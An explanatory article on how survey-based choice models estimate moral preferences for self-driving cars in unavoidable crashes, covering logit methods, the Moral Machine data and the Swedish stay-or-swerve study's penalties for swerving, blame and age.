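# Encoding moral preferences in a self-driving car's utility function: aversion to acting, blame and age

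## Crash dilemmas, choice surveys and utility models

In an unavoidable-crash dilemma, a self-driving car can no longer stop in time and every available course will kill someone. For example, the brakes might fail just before a pedestrian crossing. If the car stays in its lane, it kills three pedestrians, and if it swerves, it hits a barrier and kills its two passengers. A human driver would react in a fraction of a second, and nobody would expect a considered judgement. But the car runs on software that engineers wrote long before, so somebody has to decide in advance what it should do.

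A self-driving car can decide between options using a utility function, a formula that assigns each option a number so that the car can take the one with the higher number. The simplest such function counts deaths, but it can also include other terms. A fixed penalty on swerving makes the car less likely to turn towards people who were out of danger, and separate weights on the people involved can make a jaywalker count for less or a child for more. Researchers estimate both kinds of terms from surveys in which ordinary people choose what the car should do. How carmakers should use these estimates is disputed. Moral rules could be penalties within the function, which the car weighs against lives, or separate constraints that rule out options before any weighing. The car could also ignore moral rules and minimise harm.

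Nobody knows how often real cars will face such a choice. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, point out that the rate is just as hard to estimate for human drivers, since the dead cannot report a dilemma and survivors may not have noticed one. They conclude that society needs to agree on a rule beforehand, however rare the cases are. This is a fair argument for having a rule, but it doesn't establish how much effort a carmaker should put into the rule and how much into better brakes.

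### From the trolley to the car

The dilemma comes from the trolley problem. In 1967 the English philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Later versions replace the driver with a bystander beside a lever. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the problem in the 1970s. A large literature examines small changes to the story that reverse most people's verdict without changing the number of deaths.

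Habla, Kataria and colleagues, who surveyed Swedish citizens about crash dilemmas in *Should it stay, or swerve?*, compare the lever case with one in which a surgeon could kill a healthy man and use his organs to save five patients who would otherwise die. Pulling the lever or operating would kill one person and save five. A consequentialist judges an act by its outcome, so if nothing else differs, she should judge the two cases the same way. She can still object that the surgery would make people avoid hospitals, because that is also an outcome. A non-consequentialist also considers how the outcome comes about, or who is responsible for it. She can pull the lever and still refuse to operate because she thinks it is wrong to kill a man for his organs, whatever good it does. Philosophers call a theory built on rules like this deontological. The best-known consequentialist theory is utilitarianism,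 and in research on self-driving cars a "utilitarian" choice usually just means the one that saves more lives.

A penalty on swerving and a lower weight for pedestrians who broke the law are both non-consequentialist by this test. A preference for the young is harder to classify, because a consequentialist who counts years of life rather than lives will favour a child over a pensioner regardless of how either would die.

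Programming a self-driving car for crashes differs from the trolley problem in some important ways. The bystander in the trolley problem makes one decision on the spot, while a programmer decides for every car that will run the software, long before any crash and without knowing who will be in the road. Trolley stories also fix the outcome of each option with certainty, which no sensor can do. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, review the objection that intuitions about such unrealistic cases are worth little because people formed them in a different world. They think the most promising reply is that researchers need to explain a stable contrast between answers to two cases that differ in one respect, rather than any single answer. If that reply works, it works best for surveys that vary one feature at a time. It is also a stronger defence of the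 finding that people treat jaywalkers differently than of any particular estimate of how differently.

### How answers become weights

A discrete choice experiment is a survey in which people choose repeatedly between described options, so that a researcher can estimate the weight of each feature. The theory dates from the 1970s and has been used mainly in transport, health, marketing and similar fields. *Models of moral decision making* (Chorus, Liebe and Meyerhoff, 2021) notes that the method's founders designed it for consumers who get the best they can within a budget, and that choice modellers turned to moral decisions late. The mathematics is the same for both kinds of decision, so a commuter's choice can illustrate it.

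She can take the bus or drive. In a random utility model each option gives her some amount of utility, U, and she takes the option with more. The researcher cannot observe U. He knows the travel times and the prices, and he does not know that it is raining or that she has a headache. So he splits utility into a measurable part V and a random part ε:

U(bus) = V(bus) + ε(bus)

U(car) = V(car) + ε(car)

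The measurable part is a weighted sum. With one weight for time and one for price,

V = β(time) × minutes + β(price) × euros

and both weights will be negative, since people dislike delay and expense. She takes the bus if U(bus) is larger than U(car), which is the same as saying that V(bus) − V(car) is larger than ε(car) − ε(bus). The researcher knows the left side of that comparison, once he has the weights, and can only guess at the right side. The best he can offer is a probability.

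Which probability depends on the shape he assumes for the random parts. The usual assumption is that they are independent and follow the same extreme value distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two such quantities follows a logistic curve, and the probability then has a simple form, the logit formula for two options:

P(bus) = exp(V(bus)) / [exp(V(bus)) + exp(V(car))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[V(bus) − V(car)]))

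If the two measurable parts are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 for the bus raises it to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. Adding 10 to both options changes nothing, because the probability depends only on the lead. A computer estimates the weights by searching for the values of β that make people's actual answers most probable.

Suppose the search ends at −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per euro (these numbers, like the others in the commuter's story, are invented). These estimates mean little on their own because utility has no natural unit. If every utility doubled, random parts included, everybody would make the same choices as before. The logit formula therefore fixes the random part at a standard size, so each estimate is the true weight divided by the scale, which is the size of the random part. Suppose a second group of commuters cares about time and money exactly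 as the first does but answers more erratically, so that its random part is twice as large. Its estimates would be −0.05 and −0.25. Comparing the raw figures would wrongly suggest that the second group cares half as much about delay.

Ratios escape the problem. Divide the weight on time by the weight on price, and the first group will pay 0.20 euros to save a minute, or 12 euros an hour. The second group gives the same answer, since the scale sits in the numerator and the denominator and cancels:

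[β(time) / scale] ÷ [β(price) / scale] = β(time) / β(price)

Economists call such a ratio a marginal rate of substitution. In a crash survey, dividing the weight on a pedestrian's death by the weight on a passenger's death gives the number of passengers' lives that a respondent would give up to save one more pedestrian. The two lives count equally at the margin if the ratio is 1, and the pedestrian's life counts twice as much if it is 2.

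### The alternative-specific constant

Let the bus and the car take equally long and cost the same. The formula as it stands predicts that half the commuters take each. Real commuters rarely split so neatly, and if most of them drive, the researcher needs a term for that. He adds a fixed amount to the utility of the bus, whatever its time and price:

V(bus) = constant + β(time) × minutes + β(price) × euros

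This is the alternative-specific constant. If it is −1 for the bus, only 27% of commuters take the bus when time and price are equal. Dividing the constant by the weight on price or time converts it to euros or minutes. Here, the bus would have to be 2 euros cheaper or 10 minutes faster for the average commuter to be indifferent between bus and car. This division also cancels the scale. Only one of the two options needs a constant because only differences in utility matter, so −1 on the bus is equivalent to +1 on the car.

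The bus constant can't explain why people avoid the bus, because it combines the average effect of everything about buses that the survey left out, from the walk to the stop to habit. Similarly, a constant for swerving can show that respondents are reluctant to have the car swerve, but not why. One possible reason is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting.

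A small invented case shows what such a constant does to a car. Passengers die if it continues and pedestrians die if it swerves. Let each death cost 1 unit of utility and let swerving cost a further 2:

V(continue) = −1 × passengers

V(swerve) = −2 − 1 × pedestrians

With one pedestrian on the road, swerving scores −3. Continuing with two passengers scores −2, so the car continues and both die. With three passengers the options tie, and with four the car swerves. The marginal rate of substitution is exactly 1, so the function values every life equally at the margin. It still lets two people die to spare one because the weights apply to each additional death, while the constant is a penalty for swerving at all. The Swedish survey by Habla and colleagues measured a penalty of this kind.

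A car that used a survey model as its decision rule would compute V for each option and choose the option with the larger value. It would leave out the random term ε, which represents the researcher's ignorance and the inconsistency in people's answers, because there is no reason to build either into a machine. This can turn a narrow majority in the survey into a uniform policy on the road. If 55% of respondents want the car to swerve in some situation and the fitted model matches that share, V(swerve) is slightly higher and the car swerves every time.

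Plain logit also gives every respondent the same weights and the same constant, and leaves all disagreement to the random part. That is hard to believe about moral questions. A random parameter logit lets the weights vary from person to person. The researcher picks a shape for the distribution of each weight, often the normal curve, and estimates its mean and its spread. The probability of a choice is then an average of logit probabilities over the whole population:

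P(swerve) = ∫ L(β) f(β) dβ

Here L(β) is the logit probability for a person with weights β, and f(β) is how common such people are. The integral has no closed-form solution, so a computer draws many sets of weights from the distribution, calculates the logit probability for each, and averages the results. When a respondent answers ten questions, the computer multiplies the probabilities of her ten answers for each set of weights before averaging, because her weights are the same for all ten.

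Letting the weights vary from person to person reveals disagreement that an average would hide. If the constant on swerving is normally distributed with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2, the average person is reluctant to swerve, but about 31% of people have a constant above zero and would prefer that the car swerve, all else equal. The researcher has to assume a shape for each distribution, however. A normal distribution is unbounded, so using one for the weight on a death implies that a few people prefer more deaths.

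### The Moral Machine experiment

Much of the later argument draws on data from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. Visitors see pictures of two possible outcomes for a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, and click on one to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" By December 2017 Awad and colleagues had collected 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

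They varied nine features. Six concern who is at risk: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or large people, and people of high or low social status. The other three concern the situation: whether the car must stay on course or swerve to spare a group, whether that group is in the car or on foot, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. Each session has 13 dilemmas, two for each of the six personal features and one that is fully random. The website randomises the three features of the situation in all of them. Each side of a dilemma has one to five characters, drawn from twenty that include a baby in a stroller, a criminal and a cat. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas, excluding the random ones.

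Awad and colleagues computed each effect by treating each side of each dilemma as a separate record and noting whether the respondent spared it. The effect of youth, for instance, is the share of younger groups that respondents spared minus the share of older groups they spared, averaged over everything else that varied. Statisticians call this an average marginal component effect. The website set the features at random, so a simple comparison of shares is enough, with some reweighting for features that appeared more often than others.

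The effect of youth is 0.49, and the effect of staying on course is 0.06. The article shows two other effects as bars in a chart, and Paulo and colleagues give their values as 0.51 for sparing more lives and 0.35 for sparing pedestrians who cross legally. In every dilemma one side survives and the other dies, so each effect implies a split between the sides. The third column below gives this split, calculated from the published effect.

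| Preference | Effect | Implied split | What respondents compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | about 76% to 24% | A group against the same group with extra members |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | about 75% to 25% | Groups of equal size, matched by sex |
| Lawful over unlawful | 0.35 | about 68% to 32% | Pedestrians crossing on green against pedestrians crossing on red |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% to 47% | All dilemmas |

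In the last column, "younger" includes adults whom respondents weighed against elderly people, as well as children, so 0.49 combines several contrasts. The dilemmas about numbers are about as easy as such choices can be, because the larger group matches the smaller one person for person and adds at least one more. Even so, respondents spared the smaller group about a quarter of the time, perhaps because it was in the car, crossing on green, or in the lane the car would have missed if it had not swerved.

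The sample is huge but not representative. People found the website and chose to play, and those who filled in its optional questionnaire were mostly men, mostly in their twenties and thirties, and mostly college-educated. When Awad and colleagues reweighted their American respondents to match census data on age, sex, income and education, the strongest effects kept their order and hardly changed in size. That is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting cannot correct for whatever makes a person choose to answer crash dilemmas. Preferences also vary by country. The preference for sparing the young is much weaker in a cluster of countries that includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a cluster made up largely of Latin American countries. The preference for sparing the lawful is similar across the clusters but rises with a country's income and the quality of its institutions.

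A more damaging criticism is that respondents had only two options. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that respondents seemed to want unequal treatment because the website gave them no way to ask for equal treatment. Paulo and colleagues report that when Bigman and Gray added the option of treating both groups alike, the share who would save children ahead of elderly people fell from 96.1% to 22.2%, and 77.3% chose equality. The new answer was also the only one that did not mention killing, which may have made it more appealing. In a second study that fixed this, 38.8% favoured the young and 61.1% equality, while 81.6% still wanted to save the larger number. Awad and colleagues replied that their users could correct their results with sliders, and that the strong preferences, including the one about age, survived. But Paulo and colleagues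 observe that those users had just made their choices and may have wanted to look consistent. The preference for saving more lives remains strong when the format changes, but support for saving the young looks a good deal weaker than 0.49 suggests.

The four effects are differences in percentages, averaged over the dilemmas that the website generated, and estimating them requires no assumption about utility. They are not weights in a utility function, so dividing 0.35 by 0.51 does not give the number of lives that lawful conduct is worth. Their sizes also depend on the survey's design. Nearly every dilemma set different groups against each other, such as men against women or old against young, so respondents almost always had some other reason to prefer one side. Awad and colleagues expected that adding dilemmas between similar groups, in equal proportion, would halve the effects of most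 of the personal features and raise those of staying on course and of crossing legally. The 0.06 for staying on course is therefore weak evidence that people do not mind whether the car acts. To estimate how many additional deaths people would accept to avoid swerving, a researcher has to fit a utility model with a constant in it. The model could be fitted to these data, which others have since used to build voting systems, or to a survey that varies the numbers of people on both sides and leaves out most other features.

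## The Swedish stay-or-swerve study and its constant for acting

Habla and colleagues ran a survey of this simpler kind in Sweden in the spring of 2017 and published it in the journal *Health Economics* in 2024. Within each questionnaire, only the numbers of people in the car and on the road varied. The pedestrians' conduct or age differed between groups of respondents. This design left few other reasons to prefer one side, so the researchers could estimate a constant for staying in lane and express it in lives.

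### The falling rock

A self-driving car with one to five passengers is driving at the speed limit. One to five pedestrians are on a crossing ahead, but they have already reached the other lane, so the car doesn't need to slow down. Then a huge rock falls from the slope beside the road into the car's path, too close for the car to stop. If the car continues, it hits the rock and all its passengers die. If it swerves left, it kills all the pedestrians. Concrete barriers line the road, and respondents read that swerving right would end the same way as continuing.

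Respondents first read two pages explaining that self-driving cars would make traffic safer on average but would not end accidents, and that the cars' sensors could tell adults from children. The survey then asked them to judge as impartial spectators and not to imagine themselves in the car or on the crossing.

The researchers randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the story, which they called treatments. In CONTROL, everyone is an adult of the same age and the pedestrians have the right to cross. In BLAME, the pedestrians are crossing against a red light. In AGE, the pedestrians are ten-year-olds at a crossing without a light. The researchers chose ten because younger children in Sweden are supposed to have an adult with them, and respondents might have wondered where the parents were.

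A table below the story listed ten pairs of numbers, such as three passengers and four pedestrians. For each pair, respondents marked whether the car should continue or swerve. The study used three such tables, and the numbers of passengers and pedestrians were uncorrelated across them, so a model can separate the effect of one more passenger from the effect of one more pedestrian.

The researchers invited 2,500 people. Of these, 1,574 responded, 1,458 finished the survey, and 1,317 answered at least one of the ten questions, making 12,815 choices in total. At least 141 people, nearly a tenth of those who finished, therefore answered none of the questions. Respondents who left a question blank saw a reminder but could move on. Unlike Bigman and Gray's survey, this one had no option to treat both groups alike, so respondents could object to a question only by leaving it blank. Nobody knows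 how many of the 141 meant to object, and the results exclude all of them.

Habla and colleagues call their sample representative. They balanced it by sex, age and education, and it resembles the Swedish population: 54% were men, the average age was 49, and 23% had spent three years or more at university, compared with 18% of Swedes. But the respondents came from a standing online panel. Martinsson, Andreasson and Markstedt (2017) report in *Technical report LORE Citizen Panel 24* that 86% of the people invited to that wave had volunteered for the panel, while 14% came from random samples of the population. Nine in ten of the people in the wave were very or rather interested in politics. The sample is still much better than one made up of visitors to a website. The wave also carried four other studies, and the median respondent spent 5.6 minutes on the self-driving car questions.

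### What respondents chose

| | CONTROL | BLAME | AGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 445 | 441 | 431 |
| Share of choices to continue | 78% | 61% | 89% |
| Respondents who always continued | 53% | 36% | 66% |
| Respondents who always swerved | 8% | 22% | 3% |
| Respondents who always saved the larger group | 24% | 23% | 13% |

Most people wanted the car to stay in its lane and kill its passengers, even when the pedestrians were jaywalking. In CONTROL, 61% of respondents gave the same answer whatever the numbers, which makes their preferences hard to measure. The table stops at five passengers, so someone who would swerve to save six fills it in the same way as someone who would never swerve.

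When one group was larger, about two thirds of choices saved it (67% in CONTROL, 66% in BLAME and 64% in AGE). This is only weak evidence that respondents were mostly counting lives, because someone who always continues also saves the larger group whenever the pedestrians outnumber the passengers, which is about half of the unequal pairs. How the answers changed with the numbers is more informative, so the next table gives the share who continued, calculated from the published shares who saved the larger group.

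| Passengers compared with pedestrians | CONTROL | BLAME | AGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 fewer | 87% | 74% | 93% |
| 1 fewer | 87% | 70% | 91% |
| 1 more | 65% | 48% | 85% |
| 2 more | 60% | 44% | 79% |
| 3 more | 54% | 38% | 66% |
| 4 more | 48% | 30% | 57% |

In CONTROL, most answers favor continuing until the passengers outnumber the pedestrians by four, which is possible only with five passengers and one pedestrian. In BLAME, one extra passenger is enough to remove that majority, while in AGE the majority favors continuing in every case. These results are counts of answers, so they do not depend on any assumption about utility.

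Respondents' sex, age, income, education and car ownership did not predict who would save the larger group. Habla and colleagues also tested whether people who drive to work put more weight on passengers and people who walk put more weight on pedestrians, and found no significant difference, with one exception. This is some evidence that respondents took the role of impartial spectator seriously.

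### The utility function

The model has one constant and two weights:

U = β0 + β1 × passengers killed + β2 × pedestrians killed + ε

Only one group dies under each option, so the measurable parts are short:

V(continue) = β0 + β1 × passengers

V(swerve) = β2 × pedestrians

β0 is the alternative-specific constant. Habla and colleagues added it to the utility of continuing, so a positive value acts as a penalty on swerving. Since continuing always kills passengers and swerving always kills pedestrians, the constant includes both any reluctance to act and any fixed preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

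The researchers fitted a random parameter logit and let all three coefficients vary across respondents. The constant follows a normal distribution. Each weight on a death follows a triangular distribution constrained to run from zero to twice its mean, so that nobody in the model can prefer more deaths. The researchers also tried a normal distribution for the weights, which gave imprecise and implausible results, and a lognormal one, for which the estimation failed in two of the three groups.

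| Average coefficient | CONTROL | BLAME | AGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant for continuing (β0) | 6.209 | 2.532 | 5.932 |
| One passenger's death (β1) | −1.866 | −1.683 | −1.320 |
| One pedestrian's death (β2) | −1.965 | −1.446 | −1.909 |

All nine figures are significantly different from zero at the 1% level. The constant varies widely between people. In CONTROL its standard deviation is 8.45, larger than its mean, which implies that 23% of respondents would rather swerve if nobody's life depended on it. The "average respondent" below is a hypothetical person with exactly the coefficients in the table, who may resemble few real respondents.

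### The break-even number

The constant is easiest to understand as a number of passengers. To find it, ask when the average respondent would be indifferent between the two options. That happens when V(continue) equals V(swerve):

β0 + β1 × passengers = β2 × pedestrians

Solving for the number of passengers, and remembering that β1 is negative, gives

break-even number = β0 / |β1| + (β2 / β1) × pedestrians

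The first term is the constant expressed as a number of passengers, and the ratio in the second term is the marginal rate of substitution. The car continues if there are fewer passengers than the break-even number and swerves if there are more.

For one pedestrian, the formula gives:

CONTROL: 6.209 / 1.866 + 1.965 / 1.866 = 3.33 + 1.05 = 4.38

BLAME: 2.532 / 1.683 + 1.446 / 1.683 = 1.50 + 0.86 = 2.36

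AGE: 5.932 / 1.320 + 1.909 / 1.320 = 4.49 + 1.45 = 5.94

The average respondent in CONTROL would let four passengers die rather than have the car swerve into one pedestrian. Yet her marginal rate of substitution is 1.05, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.17, so the data are consistent with her valuing a passenger and a pedestrian equally. Both findings can hold for the same reason as in the invented case with a swerving penalty of 2, as can be seen from the scores.

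With four passengers and one pedestrian, continuing scores 6.209 − 4 × 1.866 = −1.26 and swerving scores −1.97. Continuing is better by 0.71, so the four passengers die. With a fifth passenger, the score for continuing drops to −3.12 and the car swerves. Adding a second pedestrian lowers the score for swerving to −3.93, and the car continues again. Each additional passenger or pedestrian changes the difference between the scores by nearly the same amount, but continuing starts with a 6.2-unit advantage, and it takes more than three passengers to offset it.

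Habla and colleagues liken this to threshold deontology, the view that a moral prohibition holds only until enough is at stake. In their function, the threshold is a surplus of passengers over pedestrians, a little more than three in CONTROL. This surplus changes little with the size of the crash. The break-even number of passengers is 5.43 with two pedestrians and 8.59 with five.

A car that followed the average coefficients would therefore rarely swerve. The survey's range allows 25 combinations of one to five passengers and one to five pedestrians, and passengers are in the majority in ten of them. With the CONTROL coefficients, the car would swerve in only one of those ten, when there are five passengers and one pedestrian. It would swerve in seven with the BLAME coefficients and in none with the AGE coefficients. In the remaining cases, it would stay on course and kill the larger group.

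The reluctance to swerve also appears in the raw answers, so the model did not create it. Because the model's distributions are symmetric, it predicts an even split among respondents at the break-even number. In CONTROL, 54% continued when the passengers had a majority of three and 48% when they had a majority of four. The even split must lie between the two, which fits a break-even number of 4.38 for one pedestrian. The answers in BLAME and AGE also fit their break-even numbers. Opinion was nearly even in BLAME when passengers had a majority of one, and in AGE more respondents continued than swerved in every scenario.

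### From coefficients to a probability

Habla and colleagues also fitted a plain logit, which fits the answers much less well but makes probabilities easy to calculate. For CONTROL its constant is 1.366, its passenger coefficient −0.405 and its pedestrian coefficient −0.382. With four passengers and one pedestrian,

V(continue) = 1.366 − 4 × 0.405 = −0.25

V(swerve) = −0.38

P(continue) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.13)) = 53%

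The model thus predicts that 53% of respondents would have the car continue. Among all pairs with three more passengers than pedestrians (four against one and five against two), 54% chose this.

The same formula cannot be applied as directly to the random parameter coefficients. Their lead of 0.71 for continuing would give 67%, but this is the probability for one person with average coefficients. People's constants range from strongly negative to strongly positive, and averaging over the population brings the figure back to about 53%.

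The plain logit fits less well at the extremes. It predicts that 95% would continue with one passenger and five pedestrians, and about 85% with just one more pedestrian than passengers. The survey found 87% in both cases. Going from one fewer passenger than pedestrians to one more cut the share who continued by 22 percentage points, but once pedestrians were in the majority, adding more hardly changed the answers. This is partly because 8% of respondents always swerved, so the share who continued could not have risen much. But respondents may also have cared more about which group was larger than about the exact difference. A function that adds the same amount for each death cannot represent that, so the claim that lives count equally at the margin is less secure than its narrow confidence interval suggests.

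### Why the raw constants mislead

In the random parameter model, the constant is 6.21 in CONTROL and 5.93 in AGE, but the two numbers are in different units. Comparing them directly would suggest that people are slightly less reluctant to swerve into children than into adults, which is implausible given their answers.

As with the two groups of commuters, the estimates depend on the scale. The three treatments had different respondents and different stories, so there is no reason to expect the random part of utility to be equally large in each. Hensher and Greene (2001), in *The Mixed Logit Model*, warn more generally against interpreting any coefficient in a random parameter model on its own.

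Dividing by the passenger coefficient removes the problem. Passengers are also a sensible basis for comparison because they are blameless adults in all three treatments, while the pedestrians change. Measured in passenger deaths, the constant is about 4.5 in AGE and 3.33 in CONTROL, so it is larger when children are on the road. Rescaling the AGE coefficients so that a passenger's death has the same weight as in CONTROL (1.866) gives a constant of 8.39, against 6.21 in CONTROL, and a weight on a pedestrian's death of 2.70, against 1.97.

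The plain logit shows this even more clearly. The last two rows of this table give each constant divided by the size of its model's passenger coefficient.

| Constant for continuing | CONTROL | BLAME | AGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameter logit, raw | 6.21 | 2.53 | 5.93 |
| Plain logit, raw | 1.37 | 0.55 | 2.19 |
| Random parameter logit, in passengers | 3.33 | 1.50 | 4.49 |
| Plain logit, in passengers | 3.38 | 1.69 | 4.50 |

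Both models use the same answers from the same people, but the raw constant for CONTROL is more than four times as large in one as in the other. Plain logit treats all disagreement between people as randomness, which shrinks its coefficients. The shrinkage is weaker in AGE, probably because respondents there disagreed less about the constant. As a result, the raw constant for AGE is below the one for CONTROL in one model and well above it in the other. When the constants are expressed as a number of passengers, the two models agree almost perfectly for both groups.

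The two models' estimates differ more on the marginal rate of substitution. In AGE it is 1.45 in the random parameter model and 1.06 in the plain logit, so the choice of model affects how much of the preference for children goes into the weight on their lives and how much into the constant. Buckell, Wreford and colleagues (2025), in *A break from the norm?*, found something similar in health research. They fitted models with seven distributions to four sets of choices, three about smoking or HIV prevention and one simulated. The average trade-offs, such as how much people would pay for a feature, varied significantly with the distribution, but the study found no evidence that the models' predictions did.

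The Swedish break-even numbers are similar in the plain logit and the preferred model, which makes them more like predictions than trade-offs. The plain logit gives 4.32 in CONTROL, 2.54 in BLAME and 5.57 in AGE, and the preferred model gives 4.38, 2.36 and 5.94. For programming a car from these data, the point at which it should swerve for one pedestrian is therefore better established than the separate terms that produce it.

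### Slips in the published figures

Habla and colleagues contradict themselves about the fourth passenger. They write in their introduction that with one pedestrian in CONTROL, the average respondent would have the car continue for three passengers and swerve for four, but in their results that it would continue for four and swerve for five. Only the second version agrees with the break-even number of 4.38, and it also agrees with the plain logit and the raw answers. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.89 to 4.87, so the data do not quite rule out a switch at the fourth passenger. The abstract also wrongly gives "two to six passengers" as the compensation needed in CONTROL, when this is the range across all three treatments.

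The published standard error for the 4.38 estimate is also wrong. It is given as 0.061, but the published interval of 3.89 to 4.87 implies about 0.25. The 0.061 is probably a copying mistake, because it is identical to the standard error of the marginal rate of substitution in CONTROL. The mistake affected the significance tests, since the published test statistics can be reproduced only with 0.061. Correcting it lowers the statistic for CONTROL against BLAME from 10.3 to about 6.5, and the absolute value of the one for CONTROL against AGE from 4.4 to about 3.7. The conclusions don't change, because both differences remain significant at the 1% level.

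The figure of 5.94 for AGE is an extrapolation, because no respondent saw a car with more than five passengers. Its whole confidence interval, from 5.26 to 6.62, lies above that limit. The estimate assumes a straight line, but the answers within the surveyed range already depart somewhat from one. When five adults would die to save one child, 57% of respondents still wanted the car to continue. In an ordinary car with five seats, a break-even number of six, ten or fifty would lead to the same decisions, so the utility function estimated for AGE has the same effect as a flat ban on swerving into children.

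## Ways to put blame and age into the function

The Swedish survey produced three utility functions, one for each version of the story. A real car needs a single function that covers lawful adults, jaywalkers and children, so its designer has to decide whether to change the constant, the weight on each life, or both when the pedestrians are at fault or young.

### A shift, a multiplier or both

The options are easier to compare if one passenger's death costs exactly one unit of utility. Let K be the constant, written as a penalty on swerving, and let w be the weight on a pedestrian's death:

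V(continue) = −passengers

V(swerve) = −K − w × pedestrians

In the CONTROL version K is 3.33 and w is 1.05. A blame adjustment can lower the penalty by a fixed amount s when the pedestrians broke a rule:

V(swerve) = −(K − s) − w × pedestrians

It can instead multiply each of their lives by a factor m below 1:

V(swerve) = −K − m × w × pedestrians

Or it can do both:

V(swerve) = −(K − s) − m × w × pedestrians

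Age fits the same formulas with the signs reversed. Either the penalty on swerving goes up when children are on the road, or each child's life gets an age weight above 1.

In the most general version, the break-even number is K − s + m × w × pedestrians. A shift lowers it by the same amount however many jaywalkers there are, while a multiplier lowers it further with each additional jaywalker. The next table, calculated from the published coefficients, shows how much the results of the two rules differ. The shift of 2.02 reproduces the Swedish break-even number for a single jaywalker.

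| Rule | Break-even number, one jaywalker | Break-even number, five jaywalkers |
|---|---|---|
| No blame adjustment (CONTROL) | 4.38 | 8.59 |
| Constant lowered by 2.02 | 2.36 | 6.58 |
| Each jaywalker's life counts half | 3.85 | 5.96 |
| Both terms as estimated in BLAME | 2.36 | 5.80 |

Lowering the constant (a shift) is harsher on a lone jaywalker, while halving the value of jaywalkers' lives (a multiplier) is harsher on a crowd. If three passengers and one jaywalker are at risk, the car swerves and kills the jaywalker with the lower constant, but stays in its lane and kills the passengers with the halved lives. If a minibus carries six passengers and there are five jaywalkers on the road, it stays in its lane with the lower constant and swerves with the halved lives.

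The two rules also reflect different views of jaywalking. A smaller constant fits the view that someone who crosses on red gives up some of her protection against a car turning towards her, although her life matters as much as anyone's. A multiplier implies that her death is less bad. Many people who would accept the first view would reject the second.

The shift is hard to apply to a group in which only some people are breaking the law. Suppose four people are crossing on red, a fifth is waiting on a traffic island, and swerving would kill all five. A multiplier discounts the four lives but not the fifth. The shift is a constant that applies to the whole option, so the designer has to decide whether one lawful person restores all of it, a fifth of it or none. Neither the Swedish survey nor the Moral Machine can settle this, because in both, everyone in a group of pedestrians has the same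 legal status.

### Where blame and age show up in the Swedish answers

The Swedish break-even numbers differ between the three groups partly because of the constant and partly because of the weight on a pedestrian's life. The table below splits each difference into these two parts for the case of one pedestrian, using the coefficients that Habla and colleagues published for their preferred random parameter logit and for the plain logit.

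| Change from CONTROL, in passengers | Through the constant | Through the weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame, random parameter logit | −1.82 | −0.19 | −2.02 |
| Blame, plain logit | −1.68 | −0.10 | −1.78 |
| Age, random parameter logit | +1.17 | +0.39 | +1.56 |
| Age, plain logit | +1.12 | +0.12 | +1.24 |

In both models, almost all of blame's effect comes from the constant. The weights, 0.86 for a jaywalker and 1.05 for a lawful pedestrian, differ significantly at the 5% level, but this difference accounts for only a tenth of the effect.

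How to encode age is less clear, because the two models divide its effect differently. The constant accounts for three quarters of the effect in the preferred model and nine tenths in the plain logit, because the relative weight on a child's life is 1.45 in the first and only 1.06 in the second. A designer who relied on the plain logit would conclude that children need a larger constant and hardly any age weight. The models give nearly the same break-even number for one child, but for five children the preferred model gives 11.7 and the plain logit 9.8. That difference could matter to someone programming a bus, though both figures are extrapolations.

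A multiplier alone can't reproduce the blame effect, because even if a jaywalker's life had zero weight, the CONTROL constant would keep the break-even number at 3.33, above the 2.36 estimated for one jaywalker. A multiplier could reproduce the age effect, but one child would have to count as 2.6 passengers.

The raw answers allow a rough check that depends less on the model. The survey included cases with five pedestrians and one passenger, and cases with one pedestrian and five passengers. If blame worked through a multiplier, it should matter five times as much with five pedestrians as with one. Blame cut the share who continued from 87% to 74% with five pedestrians and from 48% to 30% with one. In the logit formula, these drops reduce the lead for continuing by 0.85 and 0.77. The two effects are nearly equal, as a shift in the constant predicts. The same calculation for children gives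 a gain of 0.69 with five and 0.36 with one, which suggests a mixture of shift and multiplier. The check is crude because it uses rounded percentages and because people who always gave the same answer make up much of each share.

Habla and colleagues fitted the three groups separately, so every coefficient could differ between groups. They did not test whether changing only one term would have fitted nearly as well. Fitting all three groups together, with a shift and a multiplier for blame and another pair for age, would test this, provided the model also let the scale differ between groups.

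### What an age weight could stand for

The Swedish survey compares only ten-year-olds with adults, but a car's utility function would need a weight for every age. Research on health care and road safety suggests several ways that weight could vary with age.

The simplest option is to give everyone a weight of 1. Swedish health care is close to this in principle, because the government's guidelines put the equal value of people ahead of need and efficiency, which rules out considering personal characteristics. Another option is to weight people by their remaining life-years. If everybody lived to 80, a ten-year-old would lose 70 years in a fatal crash and a forty-year-old would lose 40, so the child would get an age weight of 1.75 relative to the forty-year-old, and a seventy-year-old would get 0.25.

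Surveys of the public match neither of these very well. *Preferences for life saving programs* (Cropper and colleagues, 1994) asked people to choose between programmes that would save different numbers of people at different ages. Habla and colleagues report that the resulting weights rose and then fell with age. The median respondent would give up more sixty-year-olds to save a thirty-year-old than to save someone of 20 or 40, whereas counting life-years would put the twenty-year-old first. *Are some lives more valuable?* (Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, 2008) asked about road investments that would save different people. According to Habla and colleagues, younger lives consistently counted for more in that survey. Respondents also valued pedestrians above drivers of the same age. Reluctance to act cannot explain that preference, because choosing between road investments does not involve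 deciding whether a car should swerve.

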